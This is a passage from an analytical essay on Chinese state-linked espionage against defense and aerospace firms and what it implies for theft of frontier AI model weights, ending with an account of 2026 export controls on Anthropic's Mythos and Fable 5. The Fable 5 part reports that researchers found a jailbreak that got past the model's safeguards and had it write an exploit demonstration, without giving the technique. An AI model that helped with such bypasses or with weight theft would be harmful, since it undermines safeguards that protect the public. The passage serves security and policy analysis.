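Leaked files from i-Soon, a Shanghai hacking contractor, give another view of the demand for stolen data. An unknown person leaked more than 570 of them in February 2024, according to *Hackers and Their Place in the PRC Intelligence Community* (2024). SentinelOne's *Unmasking I-Soon* initially left open whether the files were real, but experts who reviewed them for Krebs on Security's *New Leak Shows Business Side of China's APT Menace* (2024) thought they were. American prosecutors charged eight i-Soon employees about a year after the leak.

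i-Soon sold access to victims' networks. Its documents recorded how far it had got into each network and what kinds of data it could reach. Defense One (2024) reports that the company charged $125,000 to monitor one email address for a year, or $300,000 for three years. Either price is well within the $1 million that RAND allows for an OC3 operation. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), i-Soon's website listed its clients as the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, 11 provincial security bureaus, and about 40 municipal ones. A few private technology companies also bought services.

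Some of i-Soon's work began with a customer's order. In other cases, the US indictment says, its staff broke in on their own initiative and then looked for a buyer among the police and state-security bureaus. SentinelOne concluded that government requirements drive a competitive market of hackers for hire. Those requirements can come from dozens of offices, each with its own budget, so an operation described as ordered by the Chinese government may have been paid for by just a city police department.

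Those offices bought little that appears in an industrial plan. The Inquirer's list of i-Soon's targets includes governments, foreign telecommunications firms, and online gambling companies within China. Industrial plans do cover telecommunications, but Recorded Future's *Attributing I-SOON* describes thefts of telecommunications data for tracking individuals, which is police work. These thefts complicate the best example in The Strategist's *Wondering where China's cyber effort will go next?* (2026), which argues that Chinese groups attacked telecommunications providers for technical data on 5G after the 13th Five-Year Plan promoted 5G networks. Some groups probably were seeking 5G data, but phone companies also hold call records, and an outsider who sees only the break-in may not know which the hackers wanted.

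The i-Soon leak covers one fairly small company that sold mainly to the police. Contractors that work for state-security officers interested in jet engines or AI may behave differently. Still, the leak shows that a contractor could break into an AI developer without orders from Beijing, then offer the access to an intelligence service with the people and money for a much larger operation.

### How much overlap chance would produce

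An overlap between attacks and an industrial plan is weak evidence that the plan guided the attacks if the attackers target almost every sector. CrowdStrike found that China-linked groups attacked "nearly all 39 global industry sectors" in 2022, according to The Republic of Agora (2025), so any list of priority sectors would have appeared to predict that year's targets.

If an economy has 39 sectors and a plan names seven, a group that attacks 20 sectors at random will hit 3.6 of the seven on average, and at least four about 53% of the time. The comparison is rough because Mandiant divided industries differently and its "at least four" is a minimum. But it suggests that a group with no interest in the plan could easily have produced the overlap that made APT1 famous. Hickey's eight out of ten has the same problem, because sixty cases spread at random over 39 sectors would touch about eight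 of any ten.

Broad categories in industrial plans also make it easier to match espionage cases to them. Between 2003 and 2009, a manager at the American sprinkler company Orbit Irrigation gave its pricing strategy to a Chinese competitor. An analyst looking for a match could classify this case as farm machinery, one of the ten sectors in Made in China 2025, although the leak ended six years before that plan appeared.

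The cases that become public are also a skewed sample. Security firms mostly see attacks on their own customers and by attackers they already track. Mandiant warned that its rising count of victims might partly reflect its own growth. The Justice Department made prosecuting technology theft for China a priority in 2018, so it would have brought more such cases even if theft had stayed at the same level.

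Kao and Tadepalli provide a better comparison because they measure targeted industries against all industries. They collected 164 publicly known attempts at economic espionage against American firms and attribute 79% of them to China. Of the targeted industries, 88% were dual-use, meaning that their products have both civilian and military applications, compared with 47% of all industries. A dual-use industry was therefore about eight times as likely as another to appear among the targets. Semiconductors were the most frequent target.

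They also found that in over half of the cases the victim was one of the three largest public firms in its narrowly defined industry. This could explain much of the match between the plans and the thefts, even if no thief had read the plans. Governments list advanced and profitable industries in their plans, and thieves attack the leading firms in those industries because those firms have the most to steal.

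A researcher could separate the two explanations by comparing industries that a plan newly added with equally valuable ones that it left out. If attacks on the added industries rose from 10 to 20 a year and attacks on the others rose from 10 to 15, the plan might account for five of the ten extra attacks on the added industries. Nobody seems to have published such a test. Kao and Tadepalli used a similar method to measure damage, comparing targeted firms with others in the same industry before and after the theft. Revenue at firms that lost secrets fell by about 40% within five years, while firms that stopped the theft had no such decline. The stolen secrets were evidently very valuable, but these results do not show who asked for them.

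### China's denials

China denies stealing commercial secrets. In January 2013 its Defense Ministry said it was "unprofessional and groundless" to accuse the military of hacking without conclusive evidence. The evidence Mandiant published a month later makes it hard to believe that the military wasn't involved. It is still reasonable to ask for better evidence that the hackers followed an industrial plan.

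Chinese officials accuse the United States of the same conduct. *Military industrial sectors targeted by US cyberattacks* (Cao, 2025) reports a Chinese industry association's account of American attacks on the country's high-tech military companies. *Over 1,300 overseas APT attacks target China's 14 key sectors in 2024* (Global Times, 2025) reports that the Chinese security firm 360 counted more than 1,300 attacks by foreign groups on 14 Chinese sectors that year. These claims may well be accurate, since American intelligence services do spy on foreign militaries. But they have no bearing on whether China also steals for commercial gain, which the United States says its own services do not do.

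### The agreement of 2015

In September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets to give its companies a commercial advantage. The agreement did not cover military espionage or the recruitment of employees.

The security firm FireEye, which by then owned Mandiant, reported in 2016 that successful intrusions by China-based groups had dropped sharply. The drop began in mid-2014, soon after the indictment of the Unit 61398 officers and more than a year before the agreement, so the agreement can't have started it, though it may have prolonged it. Xi was also reorganizing the military and fighting corruption in it, which may have stopped some officers from hacking for private customers.

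A change of method may also explain part of the decline. MERICS (2023), a German institute that studies China, describes a shift from mass phishing, in which hackers send deceptive emails to many people, to long, carefully targeted operations. These are harder to find, so a security firm would count fewer of them even if the hackers stole as much as before. Espionage work also moved from military units to the Ministry of State Security and its contractors.

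In a November 2018 update quoted in FreightWaves' *USTR*, the Trade Representative said that Chinese cyber theft had become more frequent and more sophisticated since March. The office was defending tariffs at the time. The update also cited a security firm's finding that attacks on manufacturers had risen in one quarter, which is a short period to judge by. The agreement probably helped to keep easily detected commercial hacking down for a year or two, while more skilled hacking continued in groups that were harder to detect.

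The agreement probably gives AI developers little protection, because it forbids theft for commercial advantage, and a state that steals a frontier model can say it wanted the model for defense. A state could say the same about most of the industries in Kao and Tadepalli's data.

### AI in the current plans

The plans predict fairly well which broad industries Chinese spies will be interested in over a decade, although a list of the most advanced industries in rich countries would work almost as well. They are of little use for predicting which company will be attacked, or when. For example, PolySwarm used the newest plan to forecast that attackers will concentrate on research in the listed fields in the United States, Taiwan, Japan, Germany, South Korea and some other European countries, a forecast so broad that it would probably be right in any year.

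AI is unusual because only a handful of companies train frontier models, while a plan that names new materials could point to thousands. If thieves prefer the top firms in a listed industry, then listing AI nearly identifies the targets. The Strategist adds that pressure should be greatest in priority industries that face foreign restrictions, as AI does because of export controls on chips. It offers no data for this, but East Germany also relied more on espionage as the Western embargo tightened.

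An industrial plan is meant to build up domestic industry, and faster progress in China would make a stolen model less valuable. But better engineers could also make more use of stolen algorithmic insights, so a plan could either increase or reduce espionage overall.

AI has also been a stated priority since 2017, when China published a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Orlando was already warning in 2021 that AI was on the list. A nine-year-old priority cannot by itself explain a recent rise in attacks on AI developers. A plan that changes every five years is also too slow to reflect a model that moves its developer from third place to first in a month. A developer can reasonably treat the plan as a reason to prepare for standard state operations, at OC4, until at least 2030. It would need other evidence to tell whether it had become one of the few targets that justify OC5.

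## The theft of stealth fighter and aerospace data

Aerospace appears in Chinese industrial plans alongside AI, and it has been a target of theft for much longer. American prosecutors have described in detail how Chinese officers and their helpers targeted aircraft and engine makers for years. Their court papers show how a state pursues technology when dozens of companies each hold part of what it wants.

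Interest in aerospace secrets predates the use of hacking to steal them. American prosecutors alleged that people in the Chinese aviation industry began sending "tasking" letters to an engineer, Dongfan Chung, as early as 1979, according to DefenceTalk. Chung worked for Rockwell and stayed on when Boeing bought his part of the company in 1996. The US Department of Justice's *Former Boeing Engineer Charged with Economic Espionage* (2008) accused him of stealing secrets from several aerospace programs, including the Space Shuttle.

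### The F-35 intrusions

The F-35 is a stealth fighter, which means radar has trouble detecting it. Lockheed Martin leads the F-35 program and shares the work with companies in the United States and allied countries. In 2009 the press reported that hackers had broken into the program. MiGFlug, a company that sells flights in military jets, dates the alleged data theft to 2007–2009 and links it to a hacking campaign called "Byzantine Hades".

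That evidence is weak, and it doesn't show whether the hackers got in through Lockheed Martin or one of its partners. The F-35 documents in the Su Bin case are stronger evidence because an engineer who had worked on the aircraft examined one of them for the court.

### Su Bin and the C-17

Su Bin was a Chinese businessman living in Canada whose company, Lode-Tech, sold cabling to aircraft makers. From October 2008 into 2014, he worked with two men in China to steal data from American defense companies. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors' Systems Sentenced* identifies the two men as Chinese military officers. Su pleaded guilty in March 2016 and received 46 months in prison.

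The three divided the work by skill. In December 2009 Su emailed one of the officers a list of American executives under the subject line "Target". Three days later he sent the names of four people connected to a European company. The officer broke into companies' networks and sent back lists of the files he could reach. Su marked the ones worth stealing, the officer took them, and Su translated some into Chinese. All three wrote reports, addressed to the Chinese military's intelligence department, on the value of what they had stolen. Su admitted most of this in the US Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement for Defendant Su Bin*.

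Su's knowledge of aircraft saved the hackers a lot of effort. On January 21, 2010, the officer asked him which files on Boeing's C-17, a large military transport aircraft, were important. Within five days, Su had gone through a 1,467-page list and highlighted 146 files and folders. His lawyers later argued that the officers could have managed without him. In the US Department of Justice's *Government's Response to Defendant Su Bin's Position with Respect to Sentencing* (2016), prosecutors replied that without Su, the officer would not have known whom to target or what to steal.

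The documents that prosecutors examined most closely were valuable but fell far short of plans for a whole aircraft. One was a flight test plan for the F-35 that had taken Lockheed Martin almost 60,000 hours of work, worth about $12 million at the $200 an hour that prosecutors used to value the C-17 manuals. Another was a set of training slides on the device that ejects missiles from inside the F-22, an older stealth fighter. EDO, a supplier, had produced the slides, and their author told the court that a reader could reverse-engineer much of the device from them.

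### The intruders' own figures

The best-known numbers in the Su case come from the thieves, who wanted to impress their superiors and buyers. Softpedia quotes a report in which they claimed to have taken 65 gigabytes of C-17 data from Boeing, in 630,000 files and 85,000 folders. Prosecutors wrote in 2016 that the officer had claimed 85,000 files, which probably confuses files with folders. TechCentral.ie's *Chinese man indicted on Boeing design theft charges* (2014) reports that one of the officers put the amount stolen at 85 gigabytes in an August 2012 email. An FBI agent told the court that the intruders might have exaggerated but had succeeded to some degree.

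Accounts of the fighter data differ even more. *The Shadow War* (Sciutto, 2019) says the group stole tens of thousands of files on the F-22 and F-35. Nextgov's *Chinese man accused of nicking data on C-17 U.S. military cargo plane* (2014) concluded from court documents that the amount was comparatively small, and found no evidence that the C-17 data included classified information. The smaller estimate is safer because it rests on court documents.

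The August 2012 email also claimed that the C-17 operation had taken a year and cost 2.7 million yuan, or about $440,000. The 2016 filing does not confirm this sum. It cites the officers' operating costs to support a loss of $1.5 million to $1.9 million, but those costs covered several projects. The thieves' report put the cost of developing the C-17 at $3.4 billion. If both of the thieves' figures are right, they spent about $1 for every $7,700 the developers spent.

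A budget of $440,000 fits RAND's OC3 grade, even though the attackers were military officers and the target was one of the world's largest defense companies. A small budget doesn't necessarily mean low interest, because a state has no reason to mount a top-priority operation when a modest one will do. In the contest model, an attacker who values a secret at 1,000 spends 90 against a defense effort of 10. Against a defense effort of 1, the same attacker spends only about 31 and succeeds 97% of the time.

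The case also suggests that spies' priorities don't always come from leaders. Su and his partners tried to create demand for what they could steal. Su put prices on categories of C-17 data, showed samples to experts in China, and complained by email that unnamed people were "too stingy". In 2011 he edited a report on another American military project, with an explanation of the value of the data already stolen and a request for support to get the rest. Even if the customers had wanted American aircraft data for years, they may still have needed persuading to pay for a particular batch.

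### The engine makers and Xu Yanjun

In the second case, a French manufacturer and an American company were jointly developing a turbofan jet engine for airliners while a Chinese state-owned company was working on a comparable one. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment (Superseding)* (2018) accuses the Jiangsu branch of China's Ministry of State Security of running a campaign to steal data about the engine between January 2010 and May 2015. It lists 13 companies that the hackers broke into, including three that made parts for the engine.

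The hackers used some companies to reach others. They created an email account on the server of one victim, the turbine maker Capstone, to test a deceptive message. In August 2013 one of them sent a colleague a news article about a Syrian group hacking an Australian company that registers internet addresses. In December they used the same method against the same registrar and took over addresses belonging to a technology company in San Diego. They had already been inside that company's network for more than a year.

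State security also had help from two Chinese employees in the French manufacturer's Suzhou office. In November 2013 an intelligence officer told one of them, a product manager, that he would bring him "the horse", meaning a Trojan horse, a malicious program that looks harmless. The manager used a USB drive to put it on a company laptop on January 25, 2014. In February, American authorities noticed the infected computer's traffic and warned French officials. The company then asked the other employee, who was responsible for the office's computer security, to look into a suspicious internet address. He told the intelligence officer, and within hours a hacker had deleted the address.

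The French company had therefore asked one of the attackers' informants to investigate the attack. The attack would have worked even if the company's software had been excellent.

Xu Yanjun, a deputy division director in the same Jiangsu department, targeted an engineer directly. An official from Nanjing University contacted David Zheng, a specialist in composite fan blades at GE Aviation in Ohio, on LinkedIn and invited him to give a talk. By the time Zheng traveled to China to speak in the summer of 2017, Xu was handling him, according to SpyCast's *Tricked and Extradited* (2026). The FBI set a trap, and Belgian police arrested Xu on April 1, 2018. The US Department of Justice described Belgium's extradition of a Chinese intelligence officer to the United States as unprecedented. The indictment over the airliner engine followed 20 days after the extradition, Shephard Media's *US indicts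 10 Chinese over scheme to steal aerospace tech* reported. Xu was sentenced to 20 years, according to MiGFlug.

### Whether attackers change route when a target hardens

Security specialists often say that when a main contractor improves its defenses, attackers turn to its subcontractors, foreign partners and employees. This is plausible, but none of the aerospace cases clearly shows attackers turning to these targets after they lost, or failed to get, access to the main contractor.

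| Case | Routes | Evidence of a change of route |
|---|---|---|
| Chung, from 1979 | An employee | None; the approach came long before the hacking campaigns |
| F-35, 2007–2009 | Hacking, entry point unclear | None |
| Su Bin, 2008–2014 | Hacking of several companies, with advice from a businessman in the trade | None; the routes ran in parallel |
| Jiangsu hackers, 2010–2015 | Parts makers, an internet registrar, two employees | Weak |
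| Xu Yanjun, 2017–2018 | An engineer | Weak |

The Jiangsu case comes closest. The French company began investigating in February 2014, and in September the hackers were working on the network of an American parts supplier. But they had already entered another parts supplier in May 2012, before the operation in Suzhou began. Xu approached Zheng after the hacking campaign, but his department had used employees at the French company more than three years earlier. Both sequences are consistent with an intelligence service trying every route it can find and keeping the ones that work.

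EDO, the supplier in the F-22 example, wrote the slides, but they weren't necessarily stolen from its network. Prosecutors said they could not always tell which company's network a stolen file had come from, and the slides might have been on a customer's server. AIN's *Cyber Warfare Episode Plays Out in Court Case* (2016) reports that some of the stolen data had been on servers at two US Air Force bases.

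Sharing a secret with suppliers makes it easier to steal, even if attackers don't change their behavior. Suppose a main contractor and ten suppliers all hold the same document, and an attacker has an independent 5% chance of stealing it from each. The chance that the attacker gets it from at least one of them is 43%. If the main contractor cuts its own risk from 5% to 1%, the total falls only to 41%. If the attacker then puts more effort into the suppliers, even that small gain may disappear.

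Most suppliers hold only part of a design, which limits what any one of them can lose but also helps a spy make a request sound harmless. Bob Anderson, formerly the FBI's head of counterintelligence, told Sciutto that Su would ask contacts for one system and point out that he was not asking for the whole F-35. A small supplier has little reason to pay for protection against a foreign military, because it bears only a fraction of the harm from a theft. A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center therefore argues that the government should give defense companies incentives to value their data as highly as the government does.

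### What China gained

China's Y-20 transport and FC-31 fighter (also called the J-31) resemble two aircraft in Su's files, the C-17 and the F-35 respectively. AIN argues that stolen data shaped both Chinese aircraft, and points out that the FC-31's maker, Shenyang, had previously produced mostly copies of Russian fighters and had shown little ability to develop its own designs. Su had also boasted that the data would let China rapidly catch up with American levels.

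The resemblance is weak evidence, however. Engineers designing aircraft for the same job often arrive at similar shapes, and anyone can study a shape in photographs. The aircraft also differ considerably. The FC-31 has two engines and the F-35 has one, while the Y-20 has a smaller payload than the C-17, as Business Insider notes. Beijing denies using stolen technology in its weapons.

Su was translating the F-35 test plan in March 2012, and the FC-31 flew at a public show in 2014, so its designers had probably settled its basic shape before they could have read the plan. They could have used the plan to organize their own testing, which would not show in the aircraft's appearance. Earlier thefts might have influenced the shape, but the evidence of what was taken in them is poor.

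Opinions on the results were divided in 2019. American military officials told Sciutto that the J-31 and Y-20 were at best poor copies. Anderson, who had seen the intelligence, thought the loss of F-35 data was a huge problem. Both views may have been right, because stolen data can save years of work even if the resulting aircraft is worse than the original.

### Why complex weapons are hard to copy

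In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue that modern weapons are so much more complex than earlier ones that imitating them no longer saves time or money. Scholars of international relations had generally assumed that a rising power can catch up cheaply by using what the leader has already worked out. Gilli and Gilli argue that this was once true. Imperial Germany, for example, managed to build a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*.

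This is partly because much of the necessary knowledge is tacit, which means people have it as skill and experience and cannot fully write it down. A drawing gives the dimensions of a turbine blade, but the engineers who make the blade also know which small changes in the process ruin it. For a complex aircraft, this knowledge is spread across many teams, and each team has to know how its part affects the others.

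Small errors also matter more in a complex machine. If a machine needs 1,000 parts to work and each works 99.9% of the time, the whole machine works about 37% of the time. At 99.99% per part, it works about 90% of the time. Someone who copies every part almost perfectly may therefore end up with a useless machine. Gilli and Gilli wrote in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) that China was still behind in stealth, engines and aerospace software, and that even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter.

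The engine case partly supports their argument. The Jiangsu department allegedly spent more than five years taking files from engine and parts makers, and two years later its officers were still courting an engineer who knew how to make fan blades. If the files had been enough, the officers would have had less need of him, though they may simply have wanted data on a different part.

Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh responded to Gilli and Gilli's article, and Gilli and Gilli replied in the same exchange (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019, in *Correspondence*). An article in China-US Focus argues that China can save money and build new equipment faster and in larger numbers than the United States by copying American technology. It concedes that being behind only gives a country an opportunity, which it may fail to use.

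The Soviet and East German gains from espionage also count against the strongest version of the argument. Engineers in both countries could fill in what the stolen documents left out. China's aerospace industry in the 2010s was probably better able to do the same than Gilli and Gilli's examples suggest, at least for transport aircraft.

A thief can also use aircraft data without building an aircraft. The F-35 test plan described how engineers would test the limits of the aircraft's features. Such information may help an enemy's air defenses find the aircraft's weaknesses, even if the enemy cannot build a comparable aircraft.

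### Aircraft plans and model weights

AI developers can take much less reassurance from Gilli and Gilli's argument. A state needs tacit knowledge to turn stolen aircraft plans into factories and engines, but a trained model's weights are closer to a finished aircraft than to its plans. The weights already contain the skill that went into training, and a thief with enough suitable chips can run them.

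This difference affects how much a thief benefits from stealing a lead. Suppose an aircraft is 15 years ahead of a rival's, and the rival needs ten years to put the stolen plans into production. If the rival's own work would have closed the gap steadily anyway, the plans give it only five years of advantage, starting at a third of the original size. The rival therefore gets a ninth of the benefit that immediate use would have given. Now suppose a model is six months ahead and takes one month to set up. On the same assumption, the rival gets 69% of the benefit. The figures are illustrative, but no plausible setup time for a model would make the thief lose as large a share of the benefit as building an aircraft industry does.

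In other respects, aircraft plans are more valuable to steal than a model, partly because they stay useful for longer. The C-17 had been flying since the 1990s when the intruders took its files in 2010, and they still expected to find buyers, whereas a model of that age would be worthless. An industry that has learned to build one good engine can use that experience on the next, but running a stolen model teaches a thief much less about training a better one. Algorithmic insights are more like aircraft plans in this respect.

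Partial theft is also more useful with aircraft data than with model weights. A tenth of an aircraft's files may include a complete description of one useful component, as with the F-22's missile launcher. A tenth of a model's weights is nearly useless, so a developer that interrupts the copying early may lose almost nothing. But one successful intrusion is enough to take a complete set of weights if they are all on one company's servers, whereas a thief has to collect an aircraft's plans piece by piece because the maker has to spread them over many suppliers.

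## Public capability claims and national-security framing

A foreign government cannot see a model that an AI developer is still testing, so its officials have to estimate the model's value from what the developer and others reveal. Spies can supply some of that evidence, but much of it is public, and developers publish a good deal of it themselves.

### What a foreign service can learn from public sources

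A developer that releases a model usually publishes a launch post with test scores and a longer report on the model's abilities and risks. Rivals can check most of these claims within days by buying access and running their own tests, so the launch post mainly saves them time. They learn more from claims about an unreleased model because outsiders can't test it themselves.

| Public signal | What it may reveal | Can a rival check it by using a product? |
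|---|---|---|
| Launch post or test scores for a released model | How the model ranks | Mostly |
| Risk report | Dangerous abilities, including some that safeguards block for customers | Partly |
| Announcement of an unreleased model | That a better model exists, and roughly how much better | Not until release |
| Official testimony | What a government found in secret tests | No |
| Restriction on release | That someone thinks the danger outweighs the lost sales | No |
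| Sudden silence | That a subject has become sensitive | No |

Developers have commercial reasons to boast, so a careful analyst will discount what they write about themselves. The discount should be smaller if the developer gives something up to support the claim. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer has a model that would transform hacking. If a developer with such a model would announce it 90% of the time, and one without it would make a similar claim half the time, then by Bayes' rule the announcement raises the analyst's estimate to only 31%.

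Now suppose the developer announces the model and also refuses to sell it. If 45% of developers with such a model would do this, but only 5% of those without one would, the estimate rises to 69%.

The table below uses the contest model to show how this could affect the attacker's effort. It assumes that the AI model is worth 1,000 to the attacker if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, and that the developer's defense effort is 100.

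| What the analyst has seen | Chance that the claim is true | Expected value | Attacker's best effort | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 200 | 41 | 29% |
| An announcement | 31% | 310 | 76 | 43% |
| An announcement and a refusal to sell | 69% | 692 | 163 | 62% |

The percentages are invented, but the effect doesn't depend on their exact size. The developer has the same model and defenses in every row, and only the attacker's belief changes.

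When a developer refuses to sell a model, attackers lose cheaper alternatives to stealing it. The refusal can therefore be right for public safety and still make the weights a more attractive target.

### How an issue becomes a matter of survival

Officials and companies often describe AI as a question of national security, and this may affect foreign governments too. The standard theory of such language is securitization, set out in Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde's *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In this theory, a speaker with some authority presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something the audience values, such as the state. If the audience accepts this, the speaker can justify measures that ordinary political rules would not allow.

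Buzan and his colleagues called presenting a threat a securitizing move, which succeeds only if the audience is persuaded. Their theory focuses less on whether the threat is real than on what people can do once others accept it, so nuclear missiles and an imaginary plot can both be securitized. They generally preferred to keep problems within ordinary politics, where opponents can question the measures and there is time to correct mistakes.

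Calls for an AI "Manhattan Project" fit the theory well. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a Manhattan Project-style program to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match or surpass people at most mental work. The speaker was an official commission, the audience was Congress, the threatened object was America's position against China, and the exceptional measure was a huge state program. In November 2025, the White House also compared its Genesis Mission, which applies AI to scientific research, to the Manhattan Project, though most of the mission is fairly ordinary research policy.

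The Manhattan Project is an odd comparison to make in public, because the original was secret and Soviet spies still obtained the design of its bomb. If an AI successor were announced openly, rivals would know from the first day how valuable its sponsors thought the technology was. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals would not passively accept such a project and might respond with espionage and sabotage.

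Milder race language is common. The Senate Banking Committee (2026) held a hearing in June whose title ended with "American Dominance". *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) reports that President Trump announced an agency called AI Force in mid-September in response to industry leaders who wanted to slow AI development, and that opponents of a slowdown feared its effect on competition with China. But a hearing title gives officials no new powers, so most of this language falls short of securitization.

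Chinese leaders talk more about self-reliance than about a race. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo to use the "new whole-nation system" to develop AI, a phrase that recalls the state-led effort behind China's nuclear weapons and satellites. Foreign governments can also tell from this language that a state regards AI as too important to leave to the market. American and Chinese officials can each cite the other's statements to justify their own.

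### The Mythos announcement

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave the model to 11 named partners, among them Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations so they could repair their software. It promised them up to $100 million worth of free use.

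Outsiders could check part of this, because Anthropic described three sets of flaws that the software's maintainers had already repaired. They included a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, just by connecting to it. Another was in the video program FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. A foreign expert could confirm that these flaws were real, but not that the model had found them without human help.

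For many unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from a document describing the flaw. Recovering the document from the hash is impractical, so attackers get no technical details. Once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the text existed in April. A foreign intelligence service can therefore learn over the following months whether the company was exaggerating.

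Britain's AI Security Institute also judged Mythos substantially better at cyber offense than any model it had tested before, according to The Next Web (2026). Its assessment is better evidence than Anthropic's own description because the institute was not selling the model.

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, accepted Anthropic's reason for holding the model back, which was to give the software industry time to prepare. But the announcement also framed the model as a national-security matter, calling its abilities another reason why the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI. A Chinese official reading this would learn that Anthropic itself regarded its technology as part of a contest between states.

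### Senator Warner's account

Intelligence agencies were among the early users of Anthropic's Mythos. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* reported that they included the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. At the Banking Committee's hearing on June 11, Senator Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that Mythos had needed only hours in a test to break into "almost all of our classified systems". He attributed the information to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA.

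An anonymous US official later gave a weaker account, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official confirmed that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours in tests run by Anthropic and intelligence agencies, but said this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

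Warner's sentence spread without its context, and some people on social media took it to mean that an AI had hacked the NSA. Shashank Joshi, who had quoted it in *The Economist*, wrote that reading it literally would be a mistake, because the result surely depended on other tools and "very particular conditions". Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* reported his correction.

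There is therefore good evidence that a test took place and that the model found flaws quickly. No one outside the government knows how many systems it got into, if any. Warner was repeating what someone else had told him, and he had a reason to choose a striking example because he was arguing for mandatory tests of new models.

A foreign intelligence service would probably notice these weaknesses in the story, but the political leaders who approve its large operations might not. Warner's version is short and alarming, and it comes from a senior official with access to secrets, so a minister could easily remember it longer than any benchmark score. Even the weaker account would be valuable to a foreign service, because it suggests what a copy of Mythos could do to its own country's classified networks.

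### The order to exclude foreigners

Two days before Warner spoke, Anthropic released a newer model in two forms. Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted partners, and Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, went on general sale.

On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos by any foreign national, including its own foreign employees. In response, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. It described the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

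Anthropic said the letter did not explain the security concern behind the order, but the company understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A person familiar with Anthropic said the company had only 90 minutes to withdraw the model and no earlier warning of a national security threat (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*).

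Researchers at Amazon found the jailbreak, which seems to have been minor. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same flaws. The researchers had also got Fable 5 to write a demonstration of how to exploit one flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but anyone with access to those models and Amazon's report could repeat the comparison.

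More than 100 security experts and executives signed a letter asking the administration to lift the order. They described the Mythos models as "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Anthropic considered Mythos 5 better at this than any other model and therefore "uniquely attractive to malicious actors". Both descriptions may be somewhat slanted, because the signatories wanted the models back and Anthropic wanted credit for a breakthrough.

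The government lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change and wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic had trained a new safety filter that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models.

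In securitization theory, the order was an exceptional measure, because nobody had used American export controls before to halt a commercial AI model already in public use. But the audience was divided from the start, and the government soon replaced the order with negotiated safeguards. The United States had partly securitized the model and then returned most of the dispute to ordinary politics, where it continued. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) describes an August letter in which Warner and four colleagues complained about unpredictable oversight and unclear standards.

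The order also gave foreign services an official ranking of American models. Nolan reports that an administration official said no other model on the market posed the same risk, because none exceeded the level Mythos had reached. The government had tested the models and was willing to anger a large company and its foreign customers, which made the order the kind of costly signal that moved the analyst's estimate to 69%. The concern soon extended to OpenAI, which the government asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

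### The report of a China-linked group

The day after the order, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the White House had acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. The report relied on one unnamed person and did not identify the group or explain how it might have gained access. It was also unclear how the White House had learned of the suspected access. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their discussions of the jailbreak and the controls.

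The claim changed as others repeated it. Nolan wrote that Semafor, Albergotti's outlet, had reported that the government suspected the group of using Amazon's jailbreak. Semafor's updated article says only that the group had accessed Mythos. Using the jailbreak would mean misusing Fable 5, a product on general sale, whereas accessing Mythos would mean getting past the restrictions on a model meant for vetted partners. Neither would mean that anyone had stolen the weights.

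The report is best treated as an unconfirmed suspicion. It may be true, since Mythos was an obvious target and dozens of organizations could use it, each with its own employees and passwords. But the administration was defending a controversial order at the time, and Chinese access was a convenient justification for it.

### The Chinese minister's article

Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reports on a September article by Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, in the journal of the country's internet regulator. Chen described two American models, Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. He warned that some countries and organizations could now find flaws in bulk and link them into complete attacks, which put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. He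 did not claim that anyone had used either model against China.

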